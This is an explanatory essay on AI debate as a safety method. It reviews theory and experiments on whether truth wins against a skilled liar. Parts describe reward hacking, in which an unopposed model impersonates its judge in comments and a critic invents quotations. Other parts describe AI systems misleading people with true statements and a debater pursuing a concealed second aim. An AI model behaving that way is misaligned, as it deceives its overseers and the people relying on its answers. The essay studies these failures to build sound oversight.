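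Defenders of debate can argue that misinformation studies show how well lies do against weak replies or none, while debate's central claim is about how well they do against the best reply. Chess shows why the difference could matter. Beginners often lose to a four-move attack called scholar's mate, so a record of their games would make it look like an excellent opening. Experienced players know how to stop it, and the attacker usually comes out worse.

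### The liar improves too

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes optimal play mathematically. Debate is a zero-sum game, because one debater's win is the other's loss, and every equilibrium of such a game has the same expected result. So once the debaters have stated their answers, optimal play determines the expected result for each of them. A debater who could foresee this would choose the answer with the best expected result, and debate works if that answer is true.

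This reasoning doesn't favour honesty, because training also improves the dishonest debater. Suppose good rebuttals defeat 95 of the 100 lies people can think of about some question. A liar who picks one at random wins 5% of the time, but a trained liar learns to pick one of the other five and wins every time.

Optimal play can also help the honest debater. Suppose the rebuttals people usually give defeat only 40 of 100 lies, but a better rebuttal exists for each of the other 60. In an experiment with ordinary people, lies would win 60% of the time, but they would never win if both debaters played optimally.

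The average success of human liars is therefore very weak evidence about optimal play, in either direction. The dishonest debater needs only one lie that has no convincing reply, so a judge who misjudges just 2% of steps can be very easy to exploit.

Assuming optimal play also means assuming that the debaters are about equally able. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and question whether one of the debaters will have a reason to be truthful. Two copies of one model have equal general ability, but one side of a question may still be much harder to argue.

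### When the truth wins in a simple model

The complexity theorem for debate assumes a judge who never gets the final step wrong. Kovařík and Carey studied a judge who reasons perfectly but hears only a limited number of facts. In their model, called feature debate, the world consists of a long list of facts, and both debaters know all of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to N each. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible state of the world is, and updates correctly on every fact revealed. The judge can also check one fact, so the model assumes that neither debater lies about the facts.

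If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all the relevant facts without help and nothing the opponent says can change what those facts imply. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the judge can end up completely wrong.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether all ten valves in a factory are open, and they are. The judge starts out thinking each valve is as likely to be open as closed. Alice has five turns and uses them to reveal five open valves, while Bob spends his on irrelevant facts about the building. The judge still gives each of the other five valves an even chance of being open, and so puts the probability that all ten are open at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. Their debaters score higher for answers closer to the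 judge's final belief, so if both played optimally, both would answer "about 3%".

Now suppose the question is whether the number of open valves is odd. Any valve the judge hasn't heard about could change the answer, so the judge stays at 50% until the last one. A judge who expected nearly all the valves to be closed would do worse. That judge would switch answers each time an open valve was revealed, and would feel confident in each new answer.

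Distraction is another problem. Bob might reveal that the manufacturer has recalled one of the valves, which makes the judge doubt the whole system until Alice reveals that the factory replaced it. If explaining a replacement takes three facts, Alice needs three turns to answer each recall that Bob reveals in one. Bob can use up all of Alice's turns this way while saying only true things.

The valve example may make these failures look more serious for debate than they are, because Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal. A real judge would wonder why Bob, who can see every valve, hasn't named a closed one. Under the single-flaw rule, he would have to name one or lose. The model also doesn't let Alice claim that all ten valves are open and challenge Bob to name a closed one, though Kovařík and Carey themselves think such high-level claims are critical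 to debate's success.

Debate also does better in their model when each argument is independent evidence for one side. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice's three best arguments multiply the odds in her favour by 4, 3 and 2, and Bob's multiply the odds in his favour by 3, 2 and 2. The judge ends at 24 to 12, or a 67% chance that Alice is right, whatever the order of the arguments. But a short debate favours a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones. If Alice had ten more arguments, each worth a factor of 1.2, and Bob had none, the full evidence would give about a 93% chance that she is right, but a debate limited to three arguments each would still end at 67%.

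Kovařík and Carey suggest running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If that changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. This check would expose the problem with the question about odd numbers, where a surprised judge always agrees with the last speaker, but not with the question about whether every valve is open, where the judge ends up at 3% whoever goes first.

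Their main results also leave out belief bias, because their judge starts with accurate expectations. They suggest studying a judge who starts with inaccurate ones, and warn that failures they found only in the worst cases might then become normal.

### Errors that nobody can find

In Kovařík and Carey's model, both debaters know everything relevant. Real debaters have limited knowledge, which caused the most serious problem in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters. The researchers had dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions by making the debaters narrow their dispute and by allowing cross-examination. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could still often win with an obfuscated argument, one known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

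They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Without finding its factors, mathematicians can quickly show that it isn't prime. Nobody has publicly found the factors, and doing so appears to be far beyond today's computers.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a large number X and claims first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and second that it has none larger than X except itself. If both claims were true, she would be right. Bob knows from a quick primality test that at least one is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find the factors by repeatedly changing X. So he can't tell the judge where to look, and Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

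Bob has a correct proof that the number isn't prime, but Alice can respond in the same way, by saying that it must contain a mistake she can't find. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there isn't one.

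The physics puzzles were less clear-cut. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a hard-to-distinguish argument of this kind for every puzzle they had studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The claim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds of this, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough substantial falsehoods to make the false answer look proven.

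The honest and dishonest cases look almost the same to the judge. In both, one debater says a long argument is probably sound, and the other says it must have a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, the judge would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

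Honest arguments can't simply be shorter. Barnes and Christiano laid out some honest arguments about the same puzzles, and each had around 30 claims when they had written out less than half of it. Once the debaters reached claims small enough to judge, they disagreed at most about whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to expect.

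Obfuscated arguments bring back the refuter's burden in a new form. When Alice makes 20 false claims and Bob has room for five rebuttals, he knows what is wrong but lacks the space to say it. The single-flaw rule solves that problem. With an obfuscated argument, he has plenty of space, but finding the one flaw takes more work than either debater can do. Brandolini's law holds here even though the liar writes only a few sentences and the judge is attentive, unbiased and patient.

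The invoices didn't cause this problem because Bob knew the true total of every half. Experts often don't know the answer to every part of a problem. A physicist may be sure from long experience with similar problems that an answer is wrong, but that experience may not help with an argument that breaks the problem into unfamiliar pieces. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably confident of far more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson.

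Optimal play assumes that the honest debater can find the best reply, so a reply that would take a thousand years to find doesn't help. Irving and others had noticed that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Years later, new evidence showed that people could create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, with puzzles that can be stated in a sentence.

### Protocols for debaters with limited ability

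*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) tries to remove this obstacle by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step that is wrong, and a person judges only that step. In the prime number example, Alice would have to write out a proof of each of her two claims. At least one of the claims is false, so its proof would contain a wrong step, which Bob could find by reading.

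They call this debate doubly efficient because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an unreasonable amount of work. The honest debater's effort grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the honest debater still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. If an AI system drafted a long legal contract, for instance, a person would only need to look at a few sentences to provide a training signal. (A single misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies millions, so checking a random sample wouldn't be enough.)

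This is close to a proof of the central claim, but it holds only when someone can write out the reasoning in full. In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a significant sacrifice. A system that wrote a program would also have to write documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance. The result also wouldn't help the physicist whose confidence comes from experience.

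The proof also treats human judgment as an oracle, a box that answers questions and whose workings nobody examines. It defines the right answer as the one that very extensive human checking would support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the oracle's answers to the same question to vary at random, as people's do, but they don't treat any consistent answer as a mistake. If people reliably misjudge a certain step because of belief bias, the protocol will reliably produce the answer that follows from their mistake.

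In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

In the prime number example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. Claims that uncertain can't show that the number is prime. To defend her argument, Alice would have to say which probability was too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are either. When neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob now wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob needs little more computation than Alice to produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

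This shifts the burden from the refuter to the person making the argument. Bob can also defeat true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their claims, so an honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't fail when those probabilities change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. A programmer, for example, might have to supply so many tests that the program would probably still be sound if a few of them proved unreliable. Without stability, the protocol rejects some true answers, but an honest Bob can still beat false ones on average, so stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

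According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed the error.

Chen and colleagues removed the opponent. In their protocols, one AI system proves to a checker that it worked out its answer correctly, and the checker consults human judgment only a few times. This works if a small share of the human judgments could be wrong without changing the answer. Without that condition or some other helpful structure, every judgment might matter, and the checker would have to repeat them all. Both approaches therefore need arguments that can tolerate some error.

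### What trained debaters learn

These proofs describe what happens at equilibrium, which training may not reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models to play prover and estimator in debates about long reading passages. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges, and didn't learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that scale wasn't the only cause, and that training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. But each model had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what capable debaters would learn.

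Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used much stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. One model played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker AI model judged whether Alice's final answer was right, voting eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The debating model improved through training while the judge stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob.

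Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began adding comments to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

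With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The stability is more important than the two extra points, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

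This is good evidence for part of the central claim. Bob received a reward for every solution he got the judge to reject, including correct ones, and Alice still did best by solving the problems. In one version, the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers, and early in training she sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual.

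Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities and wrote in bold and capital letters that her errors were catastrophic. In early experiments with no limit on his length, his criticisms kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long responses. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debaters will exploit the judge's weaknesses by default unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

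A word limit also restricts honest criticism, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers knew they needed a limit partly because they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. A less obvious bias could go unnoticed for much longer on a subject where the correct answers aren't available.

In a blog post about the experiment, the team compares Bob to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt or innocence. When people use the system, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob can lie as long as Alice learns to be right. This is a weaker aim than the 2018 proposal's, in which both debaters would ideally tell the truth, and it would be a poor one for a debate that someone reads to make up their mind.

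One smaller test suggests that the truth can be hard to defend even for a debater who knows it. The researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever it was. In a separate test, Bob had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

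They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge. In the longer debates, the critic learned to say at first that a solution looked correct and then denounce it in the final turn, when nobody could answer. This is the last speaker's advantage that Kovařík and Carey warned about.

It isn't clear how much Bob's own improvement contributes. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with a judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective criticisms gave no measurable further benefit. In early tests, Kenton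 and colleagues instead found that a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's results don't settle this disagreement, because the main analysis used only 28 questions and the method can't show habits that build up over a long training run.

How the judge handles criticism also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding a critic helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Developers can try to meet the second condition through instructions.

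### Selection with and without an opponent

Social media and debate training both select for approval. Platforms show people more of what others have shared or liked, and training makes a model more likely to repeat what the judge rewarded. People often share things without considering whether they are true, but selecting for approval can reduce accuracy even when the judge is trying to assess it. The judge of Alice's unopposed solutions had only to decide whether she was right, and selection still produced solutions that were more convincing and less accurate.

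Bob changed the result because a solution had to survive his attack to earn much reward. Nobody attacked Bob's criticisms in the same way, and he picked up the worst habits. When the researchers weakened the judge, he began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, but she then had the last word and started using bold text, capitals and accusations herself. Nobody rebuts the final statement, so training selects for whatever persuades the judge there, much as a platform would.

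This kind of selection can make an unopposed AI system less accurate when its audience is human. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For instance, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with about 78% under other instructions.

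This doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model that has to produce a lot of facts may run out of good ones and start making them up. Nobody in the conversation challenged the made-up facts, so using them didn't hurt the model's case.

An opponent could make false claims count against a debater if the judge follows the single-flaw rule, though a judge who goes by an overall impression may still side with the denser argument. An opponent who reliably caught false claims would constrain a dishonest debater in much the same way as the instruction to use only accurate information, which made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges were more often right when the debaters on both sides were more persuasive, the reverse of what the unopposed conversations would lead one to expect.

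## Can a judge be misled without hearing a false statement?

Debate works best against false statements. The opponent points one out, the judge checks it, and under the single-flaw rule the debater who made it loses. That gives debaters a good reason to stop lying, but not to stop misleading the judge. For example, Alice could truthfully say that a healthy doctor died two weeks after a vaccination, and leave the judge to conclude that the vaccine killed him.

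Research on misinformation long concentrated on false stories. Some of it now finds more harm in accurate ones.

### True stories about vaccines

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* on how Facebook links affected Americans' willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine. They showed people the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the one quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.

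The researchers then predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each prediction by the number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

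The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor. Its headline had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline.

The 46-fold difference comes from exposure, because a flagged link did more damage per view but few people saw one. A debate judge reads whatever the debaters write, so the size of that difference doesn't transfer to debate. The finding that matters for debate is that accurate headlines changed people's intentions at all. Allen (2025) concludes in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* that fact-checking has limited power to prevent misinformed decisions. The single-flaw rule is a kind of fact-checking, so it may have the same limit.

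Bob could deal with the doctor's death fairly easily, though. Suppose one healthy adult in 50,000 dies unexpectedly in any two weeks. If ten million healthy adults have just had a vaccine, about 200 will die unexpectedly within two weeks even if the vaccine is harmless. Bob needs more words for this than Alice needed for the headline, but the judge will read them.

### Paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In one example, a seller's car has twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

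In the main experiment, 80 students played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the students earned 50 cents for every million dollars of the sale price above $38 million. The buyer, who secretly worked for the researchers, planned to develop the land commercially. When the seller asked about these plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered (misled with a true statement) by saying that the company had only developed residential property before.

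Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who had heard the truth knew what the buyer was planning, compared with 8% of those who had heard the palter and 3% of those who had heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept for the land averaged $53.6 million after hearing the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. Sellers trusted the palterer about as much as the honest buyer until the researchers revealed the buyer's plan.

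(One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers. Three of her four co-authors told Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth said he didn't know.)

These sellers were paying attention, had money at stake and had asked the right question, so attention and an incentive don't protect a judge from paltering. But nobody was there to contradict the buyer, whose reply didn't really answer the question. Someone could have asked, "And this site?", which would have forced the buyer to tell the truth, lie or visibly dodge.

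Sellers don't reliably press for a straight answer, even when they can. In a later experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate in an online chat for about eight minutes, so sellers could ask follow-up questions. When buyers were told to palter, 83% of sellers still wrongly believed that the land was for housing, compared with 38% when buyers were told to be honest. (The second figure is probably so high because many buyers ignored the instruction.) In a debate, Bob has the job of pressing for an answer, and he knows which question to press and wins by doing so.

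People also seem to prefer paltering to lying. In another experiment, participants imagined selling the unreliable car and could either admit its problems or mislead the buyer. 55% chose to mislead when that meant lying, and 71% when it meant paltering, even though the palter was less likely to earn them the bonus. They thought paltering was more ethical. An AI debater could develop the same preference without any sense of ethics, because the single-flaw rule penalizes lying more than paltering.

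### AI systems that mislead with the truth

AI models can mislead people with true statements when someone tells them to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to stick to accurate information, but still raised belief in them. It picked out suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The paper suggests that the truth of each claim (local truth) may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion (global truth).

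In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the same job among several AI agents. A writer and an editor assembled true fragments into a misleading story, and a director estimated how the target would react. The agents chose and ordered the fragments to produce a particular false belief, so they were more deliberate than a newspaper that runs a striking headline without meaning to deceive anyone. The targets were other AI agents, so this isn't evidence about human judges.

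Some evidence suggests that persuaders rarely mislead without also saying something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%). But this may just show what persuaders do when lying works well enough. A debater that loses whenever it lies has more reason to learn to mislead with true statements.

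### Winning honestly with another aim in mind

In all of these cases, someone wants the listener to reach the wrong answer. A debater could also argue for the right answer and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that wants to win but also has a second aim. The debater tries to maximise Φ + λΨ, where Φ is its chance of winning, Ψ is its success at the second aim, and λ is how much it cares about the second aim. It also has to keep Φ above some acceptable level. There are usually many ways to win a debate, so it can choose the one that best serves its second aim.

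For example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe. She has evidence of rusted bolts and of a poor design, and either would be enough. If she talks only about the rust, and everything she says is accurate, the judge reaches the right verdict but also concludes that the owners neglected the bridge.

Bob is unlikely to correct this impression, because he is arguing that the bridge is safe, and pointing out that the design was also bad would help Alice. An opponent has a reason to supply missing context only when it would change the verdict.

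Holland and colleagues also give an example of a search, which can be adapted to bolts. Suppose the bridge has 500 bolts on each side, with 30 faulty on the north side and 10 on the south. The judge asks Alice for one faulty bolt. If she checks bolts at random until she finds one, it will be on the north side three times out of four, so even an honest answer contains a hint about where the faults are. If she chooses which side to search more often, she controls the hint, even though every bolt she shows the judge is faulty.

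Their main result concerns the doubly efficient debate protocol, in the version where human judgments vary at random. Alice states the probability that each step of a long calculation comes out as 1 instead of 0. Bob can object to any of these probabilities, and the judge then estimates it from a sample. Because samples are inexact, the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice exploits this by raising every probability by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true and lowering every probability by Δ if it is false.

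If Δ is small enough, this makes almost no difference to whether she wins. For instance, if the calculation would answer "yes" 90% of the time, she wins between about 88.7% and 91.3% of the time. But the information she reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a substantial share of the total. If the bias is halved, she can still reveal as much in a debate four times as long.

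This is less of a concern when the judge is human. Holland and colleagues measure the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices or understands it. Their proof that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes works only if Δ is below 1/2,400, so Δ²T would reach 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. No person would notice such small changes in a transcript that long, although another AI system might.

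Holland and colleagues are also measuring disclosure, which isn't the same as deception. A debater that blamed poor maintenance in every debate, whatever the real cause, would reveal nothing about the cause and score zero on this measure, but it could still mislead every judge. They mention measuring how far the judge's beliefs move towards a chosen target instead, but they don't analyse that case, and they ran no experiments.

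The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern of errors as well as a single one. He can object that Alice's last 100 probabilities were too high on average, even if each was close enough to pass. Random errors tend to cancel out over 100 steps, so the judge can detect a bias about ten times smaller than in a single step. With this check, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more work, and Alice could try to evade the check by alternating between probabilities that are too high and too low from one step to the next.

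A false impression about maintenance does little immediate harm if developers use only the verdict for training. It could do more harm if people read the debate to decide what to do about the bridge, or if the same judge later has to decide who should pay for the repairs.

### What an opponent can add

When a misleading statement does bear on the verdict, debate offers a much better remedy than social media. Bob can give the context that Alice left out without having to prove that she said anything false. In the land negotiation, one sentence about the buyer's plans would have been enough.

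The digit experiment in the 2018 proposal is a small test of this, because the dishonest debater couldn't lie about the pixels, only choose which ones to reveal. When the judge saw four random pixels, it identified the digit 48.2% of the time. When the debaters chose the four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time. The successful deceptions mostly involved making another digit look like an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect these worked because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. An ordinary debate doesn't have this restriction, so Bob can point out what is missing.

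Irving and colleagues also want judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. People seem willing to do this. After the sellers in the land negotiation learned the truth, they rated the honest buyer 6.0 out of 7 for honesty, the palterer 3.0 and the liar 2.3. The difference between the palterer and the liar could have been due to chance.

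But those sellers had learned the buyer's real plan from the researchers. A debate judge has only Bob's word that Alice's statement was misleading, and people often disagree about which statements are misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, raters agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. The two agreement scores were 0.36 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

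Bob could abuse the rule too. Every short statement leaves something out, so he can accuse Alice of misleading the judge whatever she says. If one misleading statement is enough to lose, an honest debater is always at risk, but a more lenient rule would let a dishonest debater make a few without losing. A sensible compromise would be to penalise Alice only if she refuses to accept missing context that would change the answer, though judges would still have to decide whether it would.

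### A dispute about emphasis

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to switch its patients to a new drug. With the old drug, 60 patients in every 10,000 have a stroke each year and 4 have serious internal bleeding. With the new one, 40 have a stroke and 12 have serious bleeding. Alice argues for switching and Bob argues against it.

Alice says a new drug cuts strokes by a third. Bob replies that it prevents a stroke in only one patient in 500 and triples the risk of serious bleeding. Alice points out that the increase in bleeding is only eight extra cases per 10,000 patients. All four statements are true, but Alice and Bob chose each one to make an effect look large or small.

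*JANUS* (2026), a study of truthful but distorting messages from AI models, cites earlier research in which people judged the same facts differently when they were described in different but equivalent ways. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same programme to another group as letting 400 people die, only 22% did.

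The debate handles this part well. By the end of the exchange, both debaters accept that switching would prevent 20 strokes and cause 8 serious bleeds in every 10,000 patients. The judge has the full figures, which is more than a reader of either side's leaflet would have. (This may not remove the effect of the framing completely. The people who showed false balance also had the correct numbers in front of them.)

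But the debaters still disagree, and neither has a false statement left to attack. Switching is better if a serious bleed is less than 2.5 times (20 divided by 8) as bad as a stroke. Recursive narrowing can lead the judge to the question of how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, but the judge can't look up the answer the way they could look up an invoice.

Emphasis can now decide the debate. If the judge starts out thinking a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, the eight bleeds count as much as 16 strokes, and the judge favours switching. If Bob then describes one patient's death from bleeding in painful detail, the judge may decide a bleed is three times as bad. The eight bleeds then count as much as 24 strokes, and the verdict changes. Bob has said nothing false, and Alice can only respond with an equally painful description of a stroke.

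The debaters could divide the question further, for example by asking how many of the bleeds are fatal and how many stroke patients recover. This would reduce the judge's uncertainty about the facts, but someone would still have to compare different kinds of harm. An honest debater might do best to say that the answer depends on what patients care about, and that patients with different priorities should get different drugs. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this kind of answer, but a judge who has to pick a winner may prefer the debater who sounds sure.

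Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. If there is no fact about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, the judge can't be wrong about it. But a verdict that depends on which debater told the sadder story is still a poor training signal, because training on it would reward debaters for telling sad stories.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

The same problem can arise when the question has a definite right answer. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular artist painted an unsigned picture. Alice, who says yes, has twelve small clues, such as the type of canvas and the way the painter mixed a particular green. Each clue is 1.3 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. If the judge starts at even odds, one clue raises the probability that she is right to only 57%. If the clues are independent, all twelve together multiply the odds by 1.3^12, or about 23, which raises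 the probability to 96%.

As with the patient's cough, Bob can truthfully say that each clue proves very little, and a judge who treats a weak clue as a flaw will reject a strong case one clue at a time. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob has to show that Alice overstated a clue's strength.

That is a good rule when the overstatement is large. But suppose each clue is actually 1.1 times as likely if Alice is right. One clue would then raise the probability to 52% instead of 57%, and few judges could tell which figure is correct for a type of canvas. Twelve clues would raise it to 76% instead of 96%. Alice can therefore exaggerate each clue by too little for Bob to prove, yet make her case look far stronger than it is. Holland and colleagues' debater does much the same with its probabilities.

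The clues may also overlap. If they come from only four independent facts, each described in three ways, the combined odds are 1.3^4, or about 2.9 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. Each clue could be exactly as strong as Alice claimed, and her error would be counting them as independent. Bob has to challenge how she combined the clues, so the rules need to make her state that step as a separate claim.

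Bob's best reply to many small exaggerations may be to challenge them together, as in Holland and colleagues' remedy. Developers could also check a debater's stated confidence on questions with known answers. If clues it describes as 1.3 times as likely turn out to be only 1.1 times as likely on average, developers can penalise the debater for the pattern, even though no judge could have caught it in a single debate. The check is less useful for questions unlike those with known answers, because a debater that is accurate about paintings may still exaggerate about other subjects.

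## How have human judges done in experiments with AI debate?

Since 2022, researchers have shown debates to human judges and counted how often the judges picked the right answer. The judges in the early experiments had no opinion about the questions, while later experiments recruited judges who already had beliefs about them, often false ones.

### Questions about a story the judge can't read

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story and knew more about it than the judge, which is a simple way to imitate an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Few people care about the plot of an old science fiction story, so belief bias has little chance to affect the verdict.

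Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate in 2022. Their judges answered questions about a story after reading one argument for each answer, and in a follow-up experiment each side also replied to the other. Neither version made the judges more accurate. But the judges could skim the story within a time limit, so the debaters didn't know much more than the judges did. One or two turns also gave the honest side little chance to expose a misleading argument.

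Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favorable conditions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, and could question both debaters before deciding. In the main comparison, people made the arguments. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. If debate had no advantage, a difference this large would occur about one time in 25.

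Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones for their overall accuracy to be 74%. So an opponent can help most when a lone consultant would have argued for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues also tested AI models in place of human debaters and consultants, and debate showed no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies. One reason is that the models were bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to warn them. The models were also weak debaters. They quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

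The judges varied a lot in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right about all of them. Judges with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 0.2% chance of doing that. Luck is more plausible given that these two were picked out afterwards, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. This gives some support to the 2018 proposal's idea that developers should look for people who judge well.

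Judges' confidence was less informative. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time, four points above the average.

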